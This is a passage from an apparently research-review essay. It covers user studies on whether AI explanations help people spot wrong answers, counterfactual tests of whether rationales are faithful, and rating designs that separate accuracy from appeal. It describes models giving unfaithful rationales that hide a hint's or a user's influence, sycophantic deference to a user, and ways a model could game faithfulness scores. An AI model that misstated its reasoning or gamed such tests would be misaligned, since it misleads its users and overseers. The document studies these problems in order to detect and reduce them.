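These experiments support the general prediction that training favours an appealing rationale when the judge can't check it. They are much weaker evidence about the particular preferences that psychologists have studied. The results come closest to the prediction that trained models will account for the facts they mention and leave out those that don't fit. Wen and colleagues' reading model did support wrong answers with selected quotations, and the unfaithful responses in the other studies left out the hint or the forbidden solution. But the reading model had seen only a fragment of most passages, so it may have left out facts that didn't fit because it never received them. A hint is also a fact about how the model reached its answer, while the psychological experiments were about facts that an explanation of the world should cover.

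None of the experiments tests the predictions about single causes, multiple causes, unchecked effects, purposes or irrelevant scientific detail. The tangled programs are not evidence against a preference for simplicity, because the reward depended on two tests and not on how the code read. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) comes closest to varying one of these properties. It trains models to find the best explanation for a set of evidence, and part of the reward depends on how much of the evidence the explanation covers. The researchers chose that reward themselves, so the experiment can show whether a model can learn to cover more of the evidence, but not whether people's ratings would teach it to do so.

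Researchers could use Lombrozo's alien diseases to test the effect of training, as well as to test reward models. They could collect people's choices between diagnoses of equal length, train one copy of a model on those choices, and train another copy with a reward for the more probable diagnosis. On new cases, the copy rewarded for the more probable diagnosis should name the pair of diseases as soon as the pair is more probable than the single disease. If the copy trained on people's choices has learned their preference for a single disease, it should name the pair only when the pair is more probable by some margin.

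## User studies: do explanations people like help them spot errors?

Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, but training had changed the model's answers as well as its rationales. Researchers can isolate the effect of an explanation by keeping the answers the same and varying only the explanation. They can also ask people how much they like each explanation. If people like the explanations that help them tell right answers from wrong ones, developers can train on those ratings with little risk.

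### Five ways of presenting the same answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati had 125 high school graduates judge DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but seldom enough to solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct verdict. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random.

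The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- The answer alone.
- The answer with R1's *reasoning trace*, the full text that the model wrote before answering.
- The answer with a summary of that trace by another model.
- The answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued afterwards that the answer was correct.
- The answer with a two-sided explanation, in which another model argued both for and against it.

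In the results table, *recall* is the share of right answers that people accepted, and *precision* is the share of accepted answers that were right.

| Shown with the answer | Recall | False acceptance rate | All answers accepted | Precision | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 52.7% | not asked |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 56.1% | 83.0% |
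| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 59.1% | 72.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% | 56.4% | 64.0% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 58.1% | 56.5% |

These figures follow the paper's appendix, and its other tables differ from them by up to 1.4 percentage points.

People found the one-sided explanations most helpful, but also accepted the most wrong answers when reading them. With two-sided explanations, they accepted as many answers as people who saw no explanation (110 of 192), but seven more of the accepted answers were right.

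Palod and colleagues' tables don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the full trace gave correct verdicts 60.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for those who read the two-sided explanations and 53.1% for those who saw only the answer. Trace readers accepted many more right answers than the answer-only group and about as many wrong ones. The summaries and the two-sided explanations both led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though the summaries had smaller effects.

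### False trust and false acceptance

The study's main measure is *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Palod and colleagues report that false trust was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% with each of the four kinds of explanation. These figures contradict their statement that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation.

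False trust can fall even when people accept more wrong answers. If half of the answers are wrong, it equals

F / (F + R),

where F is the false acceptance rate and R is recall. With no explanation, this is 54.2 / (54.2 + 60.4) = 47.3%. With one-sided explanations, it is 58.0 / (58.0 + 74.0) = 43.9%. The false acceptance rate went up, but recall went up by more.

False trust also depends on how often the model is wrong. If only one answer in ten were wrong and people accepted answers at the same rates as before, false trust with one-sided explanations would be about 8%, while the false acceptance rate would still be 58%. The false acceptance rate is therefore a better measure of whether an explanation hides errors. It has to be read alongside recall, because someone who rejects every answer has a false acceptance rate of zero. Only the one-sided explanations had a higher false acceptance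 rate than no explanation, and only by 3.8 points.

### How much 100 judgments can establish

Each false acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments of wrong answers. If the judgments were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 points for each rate and about 14 points for the difference between two of them. The largest difference in the study, between one-sided and two-sided explanations, is 11.1 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, researchers would need about 320 such judgments per condition, and they would need about 740 for the 7.3-point difference between two-sided explanations and no explanation. The judgments were also not independent, since each person made four of them.

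Palod and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems. In this model, false acceptances were more common with one-sided explanations than with two-sided ones (odds ratio 1.73, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70, p = 0.017). But this is one of 15 comparisons, and the difference would not be significant after correcting for that number. False acceptance did not differ significantly between two-sided explanations and no explanation (p = 0.156). The study provides much stronger evidence about which explanations people find helpful than about which ones protect them from errors.

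It is also unclear why two-sided explanations would work. In the paper's example, R1 correctly evaluates an integral. The argument against the answer is that someone might misapply a symmetry property or get a sign wrong, but R1 had done neither. A model could raise such doubts about almost any calculation. The two-sided explanations could also be twice as long as the one-sided ones, with up to 250 words for each side.

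An earlier test of the idea had mixed results. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, 16 per condition, to check claims based on Wikipedia. When GPT-3.5 gave an ordinary explanation for a wrong verdict, people were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who checked the same claims without help. Showing arguments for and against the claim reduced this overreliance, but people who read both arguments were no more accurate overall than people who read the relevant Wikipedia passages. Some of the arguments were also absurd. In arguing against one true claim, GPT-3.5 said it was false that Neptune has more than 13 moons because Neptune has 14.

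### Changing people's minds

People who see an answer and its explanation together may accept the answer because they already agreed with it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) distinguished agreement from persuasion by recording people's own choices first. Participants read data about Portuguese university students and predicted who would drop out. They then saw an AI system's prediction and made a final choice. The system was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw which facts had counted for or against the prediction, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or written text.

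The analysis covers 283 people. When the system disagreed with them, they switched to its prediction in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% of cases where it was wrong, so they had a limited ability to tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, close to the 73.3% they would have achieved by always following the system.

Written explanations were especially persuasive to people with no experience of AI, who changed their minds almost as often when the system was wrong (73.3% of the time) as when it was right (76.7%). People with experience of AI who read the same kind of explanation changed their minds 36.9% of the time when the system was wrong and 51.1% when it was right, so they were misled less often but also rejected more good advice.

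Many participants hardly read the explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the incorrect option in one explanation, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The system's answer in that case matched everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. Across the study, participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the system's answer matched their first one. A rater who already believes a false answer may likewise pay little attention to the rationale for it.

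The explanations in this study listed influential facts and were not rationales from a language model. The analysis was exploratory. The groups with written explanations and bar charts used a different prediction system from the other two, which makes it hard to compare the formats but doesn't affect the finding that novices who read the text switched almost equally often in both cases.

### Longer explanations and greater confidence

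Participants in Spillner and colleagues' study spent the most time on written explanations, which contained the most words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of length more directly. They asked people to read a model's explanation and then estimate the probability that the model's answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

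The researchers used AUC to measure how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. People who saw the models' default explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

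In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanation's length and how confident it sounded. The shortest versions gave no reasons and had a median of nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident with short explanations than with no reasons, and more confident still with long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (an AUC of 0.54) than with no reasons (0.57). Both scores were low partly because the researchers varied how confident the wording was regardless of whether the answer was right.

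In an analysis of only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's estimates became more accurate. This didn't help them choose better answers to multiple-choice questions, since most lacked the knowledge to correct the model, but they could have used these estimates to decide when to look something up.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be partly responsible for overconfident explanations, because people prefer long and detailed ones. They also suggest a cause that doesn't involve raters, which is that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. They did not compare models before and after preference training, so their experiments can't distinguish between these two possible causes.

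Very short explanations are not necessarily better. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people to judge a model's answers to critical-thinking questions. When the answer was wrong, people judged it correctly an estimated 54% of the time if the response was medium length, 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long. Only seven answers were wrong, two or three at each length, so the difference could easily come from some errors being easier to spot than others.

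### Explanations that a reader can check

In one study, the explanations people liked best also helped them most. For *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each student saw ten answers from ChatGPT-5, four of them wrong. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw explanations by ChatGPT, explanations by human experts, or the probability the model assigned to each option.

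Students rated ChatGPT's explanations highest for clarity, understanding and trust. They accepted 89.2% of the right answers when they read the explanations, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the answers. When the model was wrong, they found the correct answer 47.5% of the time with explanations and 27.5% without. Their overall accuracy with explanations was 72.5%, above the model's 60%, so they weren't just deferring to it. Each group had only 20 students, and the paper gives identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from errors, which suggests a copying mistake.

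The results were different for visual puzzles, in which people had to find the missing panel of a pattern. Students who read a model's explanations recovered from only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not quite significant (p = 0.055). In a separate experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 people the answer and then the explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, but only the explanation raised people's confidence.

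An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, and a written explanation can direct the reader to the sentence that matters. The reader can also catch a bad argument by comparing it with the question. A student who reads that a pattern rotates by 90 degrees has to translate the words back into shapes, and a high school graduate reading an explanation of an integral may not know whether the rule it relies on exists. This would explain the difference between the two experiments, but they also used different models, and the explanations may have differed in quality.

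Links to sources can make a factual explanation easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people. They chose factual questions that had two possible answers and that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. One was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants read a response, gave their own answer and rated from 1 to 7 how well the response justified its answer.

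| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Justification rating when right | Justification rating when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. People clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so someone who followed a link could discover that the answer was wrong. This made the test favourable to sources, since many citations on Search Arena did not support the claims they accompanied.

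In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) told people about the weaknesses of answers to search questions. Participants compared two answers to a question, one based on relevant passages and the other on incomplete passages or the model's memory. They said which they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with truthful notes about each answer's sources or omissions. They chose the better-supported answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and 165 with them. In the other comparisons, they chose the weaker answer or had no preference.

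Without the notes, people often trusted a response because it was clear or gave practical advice. Some dismissed sources as irrelevant to subjective questions. The notes were blunt, though, and one used the phrase "no traceable origin" about a response, so people may have obeyed the warning without judging the response differently. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons. An answer from a model's memory can also be true, so the study measured people's preference for better-supported answers rather than true ones.

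### What a helpfulness rating measures

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations for right and wrong answers received nearly the same justification ratings, 5.52 and 5.51. Adding an explanation raised the rating by about three points for both. The ratings therefore measured whether a response gave reasons, not whether the reasons were good. When responses included sources, the ratings for right and wrong answers differed by about half a point.

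Palod and colleagues asked people whether the explanation had helped them understand how R1 reached its answer. This question is about faithfulness, but people's ratings were a poor guide to it. They gave the highest ratings to the one-sided explanations, which a different model wrote afterwards from only the problem and the answer. They gave the lowest ratings to the trace R1 wrote before answering. A trace can be unfaithful too, but the model that wrote the one-sided explanations had no access to what R1 did.

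The ratings were also a poor indicator of whether the answer was right. The paper doesn't report helpfulness separately for right and wrong answers, but the counts can be reconstructed from its percentages.

| Kind of explanation | Rated helpful when the answer was right | Rated helpful when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 84% | 82% |
| Two-sided | 76% | 69% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 62% |
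| Full trace | 62% | 51% |
| All four | 72% | 66% |

The overall gap of 6 points is about as large as its margin of error, so the true gap could be zero. People's verdicts on correctness were more informative. In the same four conditions, they accepted 71% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones.

The formula for preference training shows what a model might learn from each question. Suppose a rater compares two responses, picks the one they find helpful, and tosses a coin if they find both or neither helpful. They would pick the explanation of a right answer over that of a wrong one 53% of the time, and a one-sided explanation over a two-sided one 55% of the time. With β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of a right answer by about 3 and the odds of a one-sided explanation by about 8. If the rater instead picked the response they judged correct, training would multiply the odds of a right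 answer by about 40, but it would still multiply the odds of a one-sided explanation by about 6.

These numbers are rough, and they come from people who mostly couldn't solve the problems. Ratings from Cohen and colleagues' students might be a better training signal for logic questions, since the explanations they liked also helped them find errors. But developers can't know this from the ratings alone, so they have to test raters on answers known to be right or wrong. They might also show raters arguments on both sides. A helpfulness rating can still show whether an explanation is clear enough to use, if its accuracy is checked another way.

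## Tests that score an explanation by the predictions it supports

Researchers can also score a rationale by its *counterfactual simulatability* instead of by whether people like it. Counterfactual simulatability is how well a rationale lets a reader predict the model's output on altered inputs. To measure it, researchers show a reader a model's answer and rationale, ask the reader to predict how the model will answer altered versions of the question, and then run the model on those versions to check the predictions. A rationale that names what drove the answer should make the predictions more accurate, so the test measures faithfulness without access to the model's internal workings.

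In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply this test to free-form written rationales. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. Its rationale was that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't. The rationale is coherent and factually correct, but it misleads the reader about how GPT-4 answers such questions.

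### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues had language models write about ten altered questions for each rationale. A reader decided which answer, if any, the rationale implied for each question, and the researchers dropped the questions for which it implied none. If n questions remain, then

precision = (questions where the model gives the answer the reader inferred) / n,

generality = 1 − (average similarity between two of the n questions).

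Suppose the rationale about pork implies answers to six of the ten questions, and GPT-4 gives five of those answers. The precision is 5/6, or 83%. One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of words that two questions share by the number of distinct words in the pair, ignoring words such as "is" and "to". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of their six distinct words. If these were the only two questions, generality would be 0.5.

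An explanation is more general when it implies answers to a more varied set of questions. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork", so the model's answers can contradict it in more ways. Raters who prefer narrow latent scope, meaning fewer unchecked predictions, may therefore mark down the rationales that are easiest to test. Chen and colleagues found that general rationales were no less precise than narrow ones, with correlations between generality and precision below 0.05 on every measure of similarity.

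On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. There was no clear difference between rationales written before the answer and those written after it. To check that the test could detect bad rationales, the researchers made models defend the answer they had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

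People also rated how plausible each rationale was, based on whether it seemed factually correct and coherent. Among the four rationales for each question, plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012), although raters agreed moderately with one another about plausibility (0.39). Chen and colleagues concluded that training on human approval may not make rationales more precise, but they didn't train a model to test this. Each precision score also rests on only about six usable questions, so much of the variation in scores is due to chance. This could hide a modest correlation, though probably not a strong one.

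### Summaries and medical advice

A reader can predict a yes-or-no answer but not the exact wording of a summary. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore split each rationale into small units, such as "include the key event". They kept only altered inputs to which every unit applied, and redefined precision as the share of those units that appear in the model's new output.

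When people did the checking, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice. A small change to a medical question can change the advice completely. For instance, a model might suggest gentler exercise to someone with chest pain, but tell them to stop taking their supplement if they add that it is high in caffeine.

Part of the gap may come from the measurement. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the news rationales correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. The high score for news is also hard to interpret, because anyone would expect a news summary to include the key event even without a rationale. To find out what the rationale contributes, researchers need to know how well readers predict without it.

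### Measuring what the rationale adds

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* makes this comparison. If readers predict a share a of the model's answers correctly without the rationale and a share b with it, then

normalised gain = (b − a) / (1 − a).

A rationale that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. A negative gain means the rationale misled readers.

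The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. In one task, a model judged from a short description whether a patient had heart disease. The altered input was another real patient's record that differed in at most two features, so the changes were realistic. Five other language models acted as the readers. Every model's rationales improved the readers' predictions, with gains from 11% to 37%.

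This is good evidence that rationales carry information about a model's behaviour, but an outside model could supply most of that information. The researchers replaced each rationale with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3 models. Across the five families, the replacement rationales kept between 88% and 95% of the gain. The lost portion suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions, but the rest of the gain could come from any sensible account of why someone would give that answer.

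In 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the rationale was so misleading that all five readers predicted wrongly after reading it. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

A model that answers the same question differently from run to run will sometimes contradict even a good rationale. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests should allow for this variation and not treat a single run as definitive. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimates that this randomness limits the possible gain to 78% for one model and 91% for another. Both models scored about 35%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

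### Renaming two parameters

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for explanations of odd model behaviour in ordinary use, which is less tidy than sorting patients by a few listed features. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 to explain an animation script. The script contains a function that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by a parameter called "max", rounds the result down and adds a parameter called "min". When max is 10 and min is 2, the rounded product is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the top of the range as 9.

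One explanation for Gemma's error is that the parameter names "max" and "min" are misleading because they suggest the ends of a range. This predicts that neutral names would prevent the error. Gemma made it in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt and in 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The names "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, produced the error 57% of the time.

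Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation in four steps:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. That model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
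4. A separate judge scores how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

The researchers rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than the resulting explanation, which may be partly wrong or leave out a cause. From each investigation they take up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. They leave out claims in between. The table applies these thresholds to four edits of the animation prompt, which had an original error rate of 87%.

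| Edit | Error rate afterwards | Change | Claim that the edit matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | 83 points | True |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% | 43 points | Left out |
| Add a comment on what each parameter does | 73% | 13 points | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | 7 points | False |

A rate based on 30 responses can be off by up to 18 points, so the wide gap between the thresholds prevents many wrong labels. The false claims are also plausible, since the investigating model selected each edit for testing.

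The same method can expose an appealing but unfaithful rationale. When a user asked Qwen3 to pick two shows from a list of 14, it always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses.

### Training models to predict and to explain

Karvonen and colleagues used the results to train two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters. In one kind of training, the model read its own earlier response and a claim about an edit, and learned to answer yes or no. In the other, it learned to describe the causes of its behaviour and the experiments that supported them.

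Prediction training generalised well. Both models improved on new investigations, on prompts from a different source, and on tests with planted hints, which the training had not targeted. On the new investigations, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did from reading the same response. However, they did not seem to be relying on introspection, because a different model trained on the same data about an 8-billion-parameter Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did.

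Explanation training had mixed results. The table shows one of the tests with hints, in which users asked for a verdict on a personal dispute and gave their own opinion. The models trained to predict had to say whether their verdict would change without the opinion, while those trained to explain had to say why they had reached their verdict.

| Model and training | Blamed the opinion when it had changed the verdict | Blamed the opinion when it had not |
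|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, trained to predict | 82% | 9% |
| 8 billion, trained to explain | 84% | 82% |
| 397 billion, trained to predict | 11% | 0% |
| 397 billion, trained to explain | 61% | 31% |

Before training, the smaller model almost never mentioned the user's opinion in its explanations. Afterward, it named the opinion as the cause almost regardless of whether it had mattered. The larger model learned to partly distinguish cases where the opinion had mattered from cases where it hadn't. Explaining is harder than predicting, probably in part because the prediction question already names the possible cause.

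Karvonen and colleagues then gave the explanations to five other models, which used them to judge claims from new investigations. Explanations written before training didn't help any of these readers. Those written after training helped the weakest readers but misled the strongest, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The training examples may have encouraged such predictions, since they were reports of experiments that stated, for example, that neutral names produce the right range 97% of the time. A model that writes such a report about a new response has run no experiments, so it has to guess the results, and its guesses look like evidence, as irrelevant citations do.

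The researchers suggest their tests may understate what the models learned. When the true cause was one clear trigger, such as a particular phrase, the trained models mentioned it more often. The researchers also suggest that rationales helped in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* but not in their own study because sorting structured records is easier to explain than a strange mistake in an open-ended conversation.

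### Rewarding faithful rationales

Developers can reward rationales that pass the test instead of showing a model good explanations to copy. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) did this with prompts that contained a hint, such as a professor's opinion. A second model, the simulator, read the rationale and predicted what the first model would have answered without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its rationale to state the hint's influence, stopping when the simulator predicted correctly or after ten rewrites. Training then made the successful rationales more probable and the failed ones less so.

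In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered no both before and after training, but would have answered yes without the user's opinion. Before training, it justified its answer by calling the act minor. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view. A human rater might well mark this rationale down for arguing one way and answering the other, as GPT-4o did with similar rationales in Chua and Evans's comparison. The simulator rewards it because it reveals what the model would have answered without the user's opinion.

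On one set of logic questions, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. A measure that combines detections and false alarms rose by 31 to 48 points across four sets of questions.

Without planted hints, the benefit was much smaller. When Hase and Potts had a language model write related questions, for example by asking about the least instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, even that gain came from changes in the model's answers, since a simulator that never saw the rationale improved too. Training on hints didn't help with the related questions, and it barely helped with hints against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect.

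Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a simpler reward. They inserted a word or an opinion into a question and checked whether the answer changed. The rationale earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that changed the answer or left out one that didn't. For example, a model might say that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report because Jordan wanted to be helpful. If inserting "secretly" before "stayed late" changes the motive in the answer to taking credit, a faithful rationale should mention the secrecy.

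They measured success by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the rationale mentioned it. For inserted words, it rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and 0.40 for Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters. The insertion changed the answer in half of the test cases. If the model also mentions the insertion half the time,

correlation = 2 × (share of cases where mention and influence agree) − 1,

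so 0.54 means that the rationale was right about the insertion in 77% of cases. The correlations for inserted opinions are harder to trust, because the paper gives identical figures for this method and for a different kind of training.

In that other training, models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, but they still didn't mention the influential words in their rationales. As in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, they learned to predict their behaviour without learning to explain it. The skill also transferred poorly between words and opinions. Only Llama 3.1 showed any transfer, with a correlation of 0.18 on opinions after training on words.

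Better disclosure may not explain all of the improvement. Before training began, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the models' answers, and they didn't update these records. They acknowledge that the answers may have drifted towards the records, which would raise the correlation even if the rationales had not improved.

### Predictable but false

All these tests measure whether a rationale is faithful to the model's behavior, not whether it is accurate about the world. Suppose a model's rationale is that air moves faster over a wing because the upper surface is longer. A reader would predict that, for a wing with equally long surfaces, the model will answer that there is no difference in speed. If it does, the rationale passes, even though air also moves faster over such a wing when it is tilted. Similarly, the trained model in the doughnut example still deferred to the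 user and only became more candid about it. Faithful rationales can still help people find such faults.

### Which reader, and which questions

A score also depends on who makes the predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that rationales helped both people and AI judges. A weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 31 points, while a stronger judge, which could already predict more of the answers unaided, gained about 15. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, the same explanations improved some readers' predictions and worsened others', so a developer could make the explanations score well or badly by choosing the reader.

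An AI reader may also barely use the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how a smaller model would sort texts, such as biographies by occupation. The smaller model was wrong on half of the test cases, so a reader that always gave the true category would score 50%. On several datasets, readers that saw only the category names scored above 70%, because they made many of the same mistakes as the smaller model. Explanations added little to these scores. One method's explanation was that words about dentistry and teeth count towards "dentist", and another's was that words about professors and scholarship count against it, but readers' average scores were the same with both.

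Researchers can try to prevent this by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 0". Poché and colleagues showed that the best-scoring explanation is then one that only reveals that Class 0 means "surgeon", without explaining how the smaller model decides. They recommend including an explanation of this kind in every test for comparison, using several readers, and choosing more cases where the model makes mistakes.

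The choice of altered questions matters as much as the choice of reader. If the questions are too similar to the original, readers can predict correctly by repeating the original answer, but if they are too different, readers need information about the model that the explanation doesn't give. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a model that explains why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model would say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader has to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill. A test can also miss the real cause of an answer. Someone who checked the *Phineas and Ferb* rationale only by replacing the show with an obscure one would not discover that the show's place on the list affected the answer.

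### Gaming the test

Training on any of these scores rewards a model for raising the score, even if its explanations don't improve. A model that answers yes to everything is perfectly predictable, so its precision can reach 100%. The normalised gain doesn't reward this, because readers would soon predict the model's answers without a rationale. A model can also raise its precision by writing a rationale so narrow that it applies to almost nothing, so Chen and colleagues measure generality separately.

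Cheah and colleagues' reward gives no advantage to a model that mentions every insertion or none, because each policy is right half the time. They also found that the models had not started to copy large parts of the question. But the rationales became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. A short rationale has fewer chances to mention something irrelevant, but it may also leave out context that a reader needs.

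### Testing explanations of reward models

Researchers can use the same kind of test to find out what a reward model favours. In *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model names a feature that might explain why one response scored higher than another. The researchers then add the feature to the lower-scoring response, remove it from the higher-scoring one, and score both again. An explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. Explanations from GPT-4o passed 35 to 38% of the time, and those from smaller models trained on the results of such tests passed 38 to 48%.

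This method could show whether reward models favour rationales that cite a single cause or a purpose. To test for purposes, researchers could add a true or false purpose to one rationale and remove it from another, while keeping the length the same, and see whether the scores change.

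## Rating designs that separate accuracy from appeal

Adding a feature to a response can show that raters like the feature, but not how much accuracy they would give up for it. Researchers can measure this by varying accuracy and one appealing feature independently, which gives four versions of each rationale: accurate or inaccurate, with or without the feature. The experiments on irrelevant neuroscience and on testosterone in lizards used this *factorial* design, though participants in most of them rated explanations instead of choosing between two. The same design could test preferences for single causes, breadth and purposes, with raters choosing between two versions as they do in preference training.

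### When accuracy and appeal conflict

The Bradley-Terry model needs only a small extension to separate the two influences. The probability that a rater chooses the first of two rationales becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × A + f × F))).

A is 1 if only the first rationale is accurate, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if they are equally accurate. F is coded the same way for the feature. Zhao and colleagues used a similar model to estimate how style affects researchers' votes, and *MedArena* (2026) does the same for clinicians' votes. Neither model includes a term for whether the answer was true.

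Fitting the model to raters' choices gives the coefficients a and f. The ratio f/a measures how much raters value the feature relative to accuracy. A ratio of 0.5 means the feature is worth half as much to them as avoiding the error. If the ratio is above 1, they prefer an inaccurate rationale with the feature to an accurate one without it.

The percentages in this table are invented. The first two rows determine a and f, and the last two follow from the model.

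| Pair | Difference in score | Raters' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate or inaccurate, with the feature in both or neither | a | Accurate one: 65% |
| With or without the feature, equally accurate | f | One with the feature: 70% |
| Accurate with the feature, or inaccurate without it | a + f | Accurate one: 81% |
| Accurate without the feature, or inaccurate with it | a − f | Accurate one: 44% |

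Here a is the natural logarithm of 65/35, or 0.62, and f is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or 0.85. The ratio f/a is 1.37, so these raters favor the inaccurate rationale when only it has the feature, choosing it 56% of the time. With β = 0.1, training on those choices would multiply the odds of the inaccurate rationale over the accurate one by about 10.

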